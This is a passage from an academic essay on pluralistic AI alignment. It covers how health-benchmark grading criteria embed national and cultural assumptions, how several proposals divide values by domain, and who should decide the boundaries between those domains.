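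Requiring American prices penalises a correct answer to the woman most likely to be asking Myna Bolo, though it isn't absurd to expect them from a general chatbot when the question doesn't name a country. Dey and colleagues, who worked with the charity that runs Myna Bolo, also think the criteria favour a professional's idea of a good answer. The chatbot's users prefer short next steps and warning signs to several hundred words of guidelines.

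I find another of their examples less convincing. A woman who gave birth two weeks ago cries every day, can't sleep, and asks for medicine, "maybe herbal". Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. Under the grading criterion, the answer should have named antidepressants. Dey and colleagues reply that a chatbot perhaps shouldn't suggest prescription drugs without a consultation. That's fair, but an answer that opens with tea could make serious depression sound minor.

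For the coil, the criterion requires the answer to include information about money. It doesn't cover whether the state should pay, or whether a cheaper method would be good enough for someone who is short of money. This hardly matters while the AI only gives advice, because the woman decides for herself. It would matter if the same AI managed the clinic's budget and tried to satisfy criteria that weren't written to represent the people who fund the clinic.

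A criterion that looks purely medical can depend on how a country pays for care. To adapt 79 conversations for Japan, Hisada and colleagues replaced an insurer's list of approved providers with the screening programmes that Japanese towns, employers and insurers offer. They also changed emergency numbers, drugs and blood-pressure guidelines. The grader's verdict on the modified criteria differed from its verdict on a plain translation in 17.7 percent of cases, compared with 7.3 percent when it marked the same thing again. The ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed most of these changes.

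Religious custom raises a more direct conflict. *CCBENCH* (2026) tests whether health answers respect the user's cultural norms. In one example, an answer fails because it tells someone fasting for Ramadan to take medication at the usual times instead of after sunset. But a physician might have good reason to insist on the usual times for drugs that need evenly spaced doses.

Suppose a single list of criteria, with invented weights, gives 8 points for safe spacing, 4 for respecting the fast, and 5 for suggesting that the patient ask about a once-daily version:

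| Answer | Score if the fast is worth 4 | Score if the fast is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the usual times | 8/17 = 47% | 8/22 = 36% |
| Take every dose after sunset | 4/17 = 24% | 9/22 = 41% |
| Ask about a once-daily version to take after sunset | 17/17 = 100% | 22/22 = 100% |

This is weighted aggregation, so if physicians set all the weights, they decide how much a fast is worth. The last answer avoids this problem only if a suitable drug exists.

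Physician-graded tests don't require dividing decisions by subject, since a developer can put the same answer through a health test and a cultural test and publish both scores. The conflict appears when the developer uses the scores to train a model, because the model has to give the patient one answer.

### Three proposals for serving many values

Several papers from 2026 argue that AI should serve different values in different settings. They raise the questions of how an AI with an issue-specific base knows which domain it is in and what it does if two apply.

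In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harm. Because people disagree about what a good life is, they propose a "polycentric" system with many centres of authority. Companies would supply fairly flexible models, and communities, professional bodies and charities would add their own values. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Laukkonen and colleagues also want an AI's standards to fit its role, so that a tutor follows the ethics of teaching and a mediator is impartial.

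In this scheme, whoever sets up the AI largely determines its domain by choosing its role and its package of values. This works until the conversation moves to another subject. If a child tells the homeschooling tutor that she has stopped eating lunch to study longer, she has raised a health matter with a system accountable to an educational charity. The chapter on governance includes no test for detecting such a change. Laukkonen and colleagues say that conflicts between values may require new forms of arbitration and teams that continuously monitor AI agents, but they don't say who would arbitrate or by what rule.

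Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, leave more of the decision to the model. They want it to infer which values apply from the user's role, the domain, the institution and the cultural setting, so that a clinician and a patient can get different answers for good reasons. They mention technical methods for adapting a model to its context, but the main text has no rule for where one domain ends and another begins. Their more specific tests are for other problems: conflict between objectives, disagreement among the people with a legitimate stake, and missing information.

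They do propose an order of steps for when these occur together. In their example, a hospital's compliance officer urgently wants a briefing for the board about a spreadsheet that a contractor may have leaked. The AI should first apply the rules on privacy and law, then find out whether the officer is authorised and what has actually leaked. After that it should consider the different interests of patients, the board and the contractor, and only then provide a briefing without personal details.

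This priority rule is sensible for the spreadsheet but less helpful when two strict rules conflict. If health law required the hospital to warn particular patients and privacy law forbade it to look up who they were, both rules would belong to the first step. In a small trial with 91 difficult prompts and four models, Bao and colleagues judged that only 13.7 percent of the responses handled the difficulty properly. Current models therefore don't seem to follow such a process unprompted.

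*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) starts from the economic idea of a principal, someone who delegates a task to an agent. An AI has many principals, including its developers, its users and people who never chose to deal with it, and who they are depends on the context. An AI can therefore be well aligned for one principal and badly aligned for another. LaCroix's example is software that predicts crime from past arrest records. It sends more police to places that were already heavily policed, where residents have the least power to correct it.

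LaCroix's framework helps to show who is losing out, but it doesn't include a test for identifying a particular decision's principals. If principals conflict, they have to negotiate through institutions. LaCroix also expects alignment to get harder as AI becomes more general and more widely used, and contrasts general models with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and has a narrow goal and few direct stakeholders. Confining a system to one job settles its domain in advance, but a ChatGPT user can ask for help with a tax return and a rash in the same message.

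### Whether a model can recognise the domain

An AI that sorts decisions into domains should give the same answer when someone rephrases the question without changing the facts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested a similar kind of consistency in nine AI models. The researchers gave the models three dilemmas, including one about an agent that detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. Each dilemma came in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts, and the researchers ran every version 100 times.

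In the most extreme case, rewording changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three dilemmas, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another. This evidence is indirect because the models were choosing actions, not naming domains. Still, the festival's publics would have reason to worry if wording the decision as "withdraw a trading permit" rather than "prevent a large crowd" led the AI to consult different people.

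HealthBench itself provides more direct evidence that models classify inconsistently. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify its criteria, one labeled 71 percent of them normative and another labeled 91 percent normative. The models were sorting short written rules into three categories, which is surely easier than deciding whether a festival is mainly about health. Better models may be more consistent, but a consistent model could still have learned somebody's contestable idea of what health covers.

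### Who should draw the partition

The simplest choice for drawing the boundaries between subjects is the developer, who already does it. A developer can publish its boundaries and take the blame for bad ones. But it also has an interest in where they fall. It may prefer a broad definition of health if it sells a health product, or a narrow one if it fears medical regulation.

An AI could also group decisions by how strongly their effects interact. Two questions belong in the same domain if the best answer to one depends heavily on the other, and they can be separated if it hardly does. This method relies less on words such as "health" than OpenAI's boundary does.

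The strength of an interaction depends on values, though. Suppose the AI has to group the festival with either the stay-at-home notice or the extra buses. Sending the notice would change the festival's takings by £40,000 and the number of people it makes ill by 16. Running the buses would change them by £50,000 and 6. If one case of illness counts for v pounds, and the AI adds up the sizes of the changes, the links are:

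- festival and notice: 40,000 + 16v
- festival and buses: 50,000 + 6v

The two are equal when v, the value of avoiding a case of illness, is £1,000. The festival belongs with the health notices if v is higher and with transport if it is lower. So the AI needs a value for v before it can determine which public to ask for one. It also needs a threshold for how strong a link has to be, and even a perfect set of groups wouldn't determine which people belong with each.

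The remaining possibility is that the idealized values of all humanity, or of everyone in the city, could decide which public gets which decisions. This is the most attractive answer in principle, but it requires the single base that issue-specific bases were supposed to replace. The AI must already have one group that includes everybody, a way to combine their values, and a rule for when they disagree.

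The health, economic and cultural publics can't each decide where their own domain ends, because all three may claim the festival. If a new public handles boundary disputes, somebody has to decide who belongs to it and which disputes count as boundary disputes. As in the boundary problem, the group has to exist before the procedure that is supposed to authorise it can start.

Separate publics can still be useful when an AI starts from an undivided base, because people often agree about who should decide something while disagreeing about what to decide. A Muslim and an atheist may disagree about fasting but agree that an adult patient should choose when to take her own medicine. An AI that acts only where idealized people largely agree could adopt the parts of a partition that nearly everyone supports and leave the rest undivided. But that agreement is likely to be weakest for cross-cutting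 decisions like the festival, which need a partition most.

### Whether the regress does any harm

If a partition is legitimate only when an earlier legitimate procedure chose it, the regress never ends and no partition is legitimate. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson's example of a monarch who lays down fair voting rules suggests that this requirement is too strict. By the same reasoning, a developer could draw a rough partition for the publics to use, as long as they could also change it. But the developer might keep its power afterwards, whereas the monarch gives it up.

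A provisional partition would also have to keep up with people's changing values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a related danger with a mathematical model of people and their personal AI assistants. Each person's values follow changing conditions, while the assistant pulls them back towards its own picture of what that person used to value. Suppose conditions drift at a steady speed v. If we leave out random changes and the influence of friends, their equations imply that a person's values end up behind by

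(v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

where w is how fast the person learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, people lag three times as far behind as they would without an assistant. If the assistant updates five times as fast, they lag only 1.4 times as far.

The model is about personal values, and it assumes that each set of conditions has a best set of values, which many people would dispute. But a fixed partition could plausibly have a similar effect. If an AI treats school meals as a health matter for 20 years, people may come to think of them that way because they have never seen anyone else decide. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which a person and an assistant keep agreeing with each other while both lose touch with the world. The same could happen to a public and the AI that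 consults it, so somebody outside that public needs the power to reopen a boundary.

The rule for changing the partition therefore matters more than the first draft. If every public has to consent, the health public can keep any decision that the draft gave it by mistake. If a majority of the publics is enough, the economic and cultural publics can together take over the health domain. The city could instead make the partition expire every few years unless the residents, voting as one group, renew it. The undivided public would then have the final say, but would have to act only at renewals and when someone challenged a boundary. The city would also need to say who decides while a challenge is pending, since the festival is this weekend.
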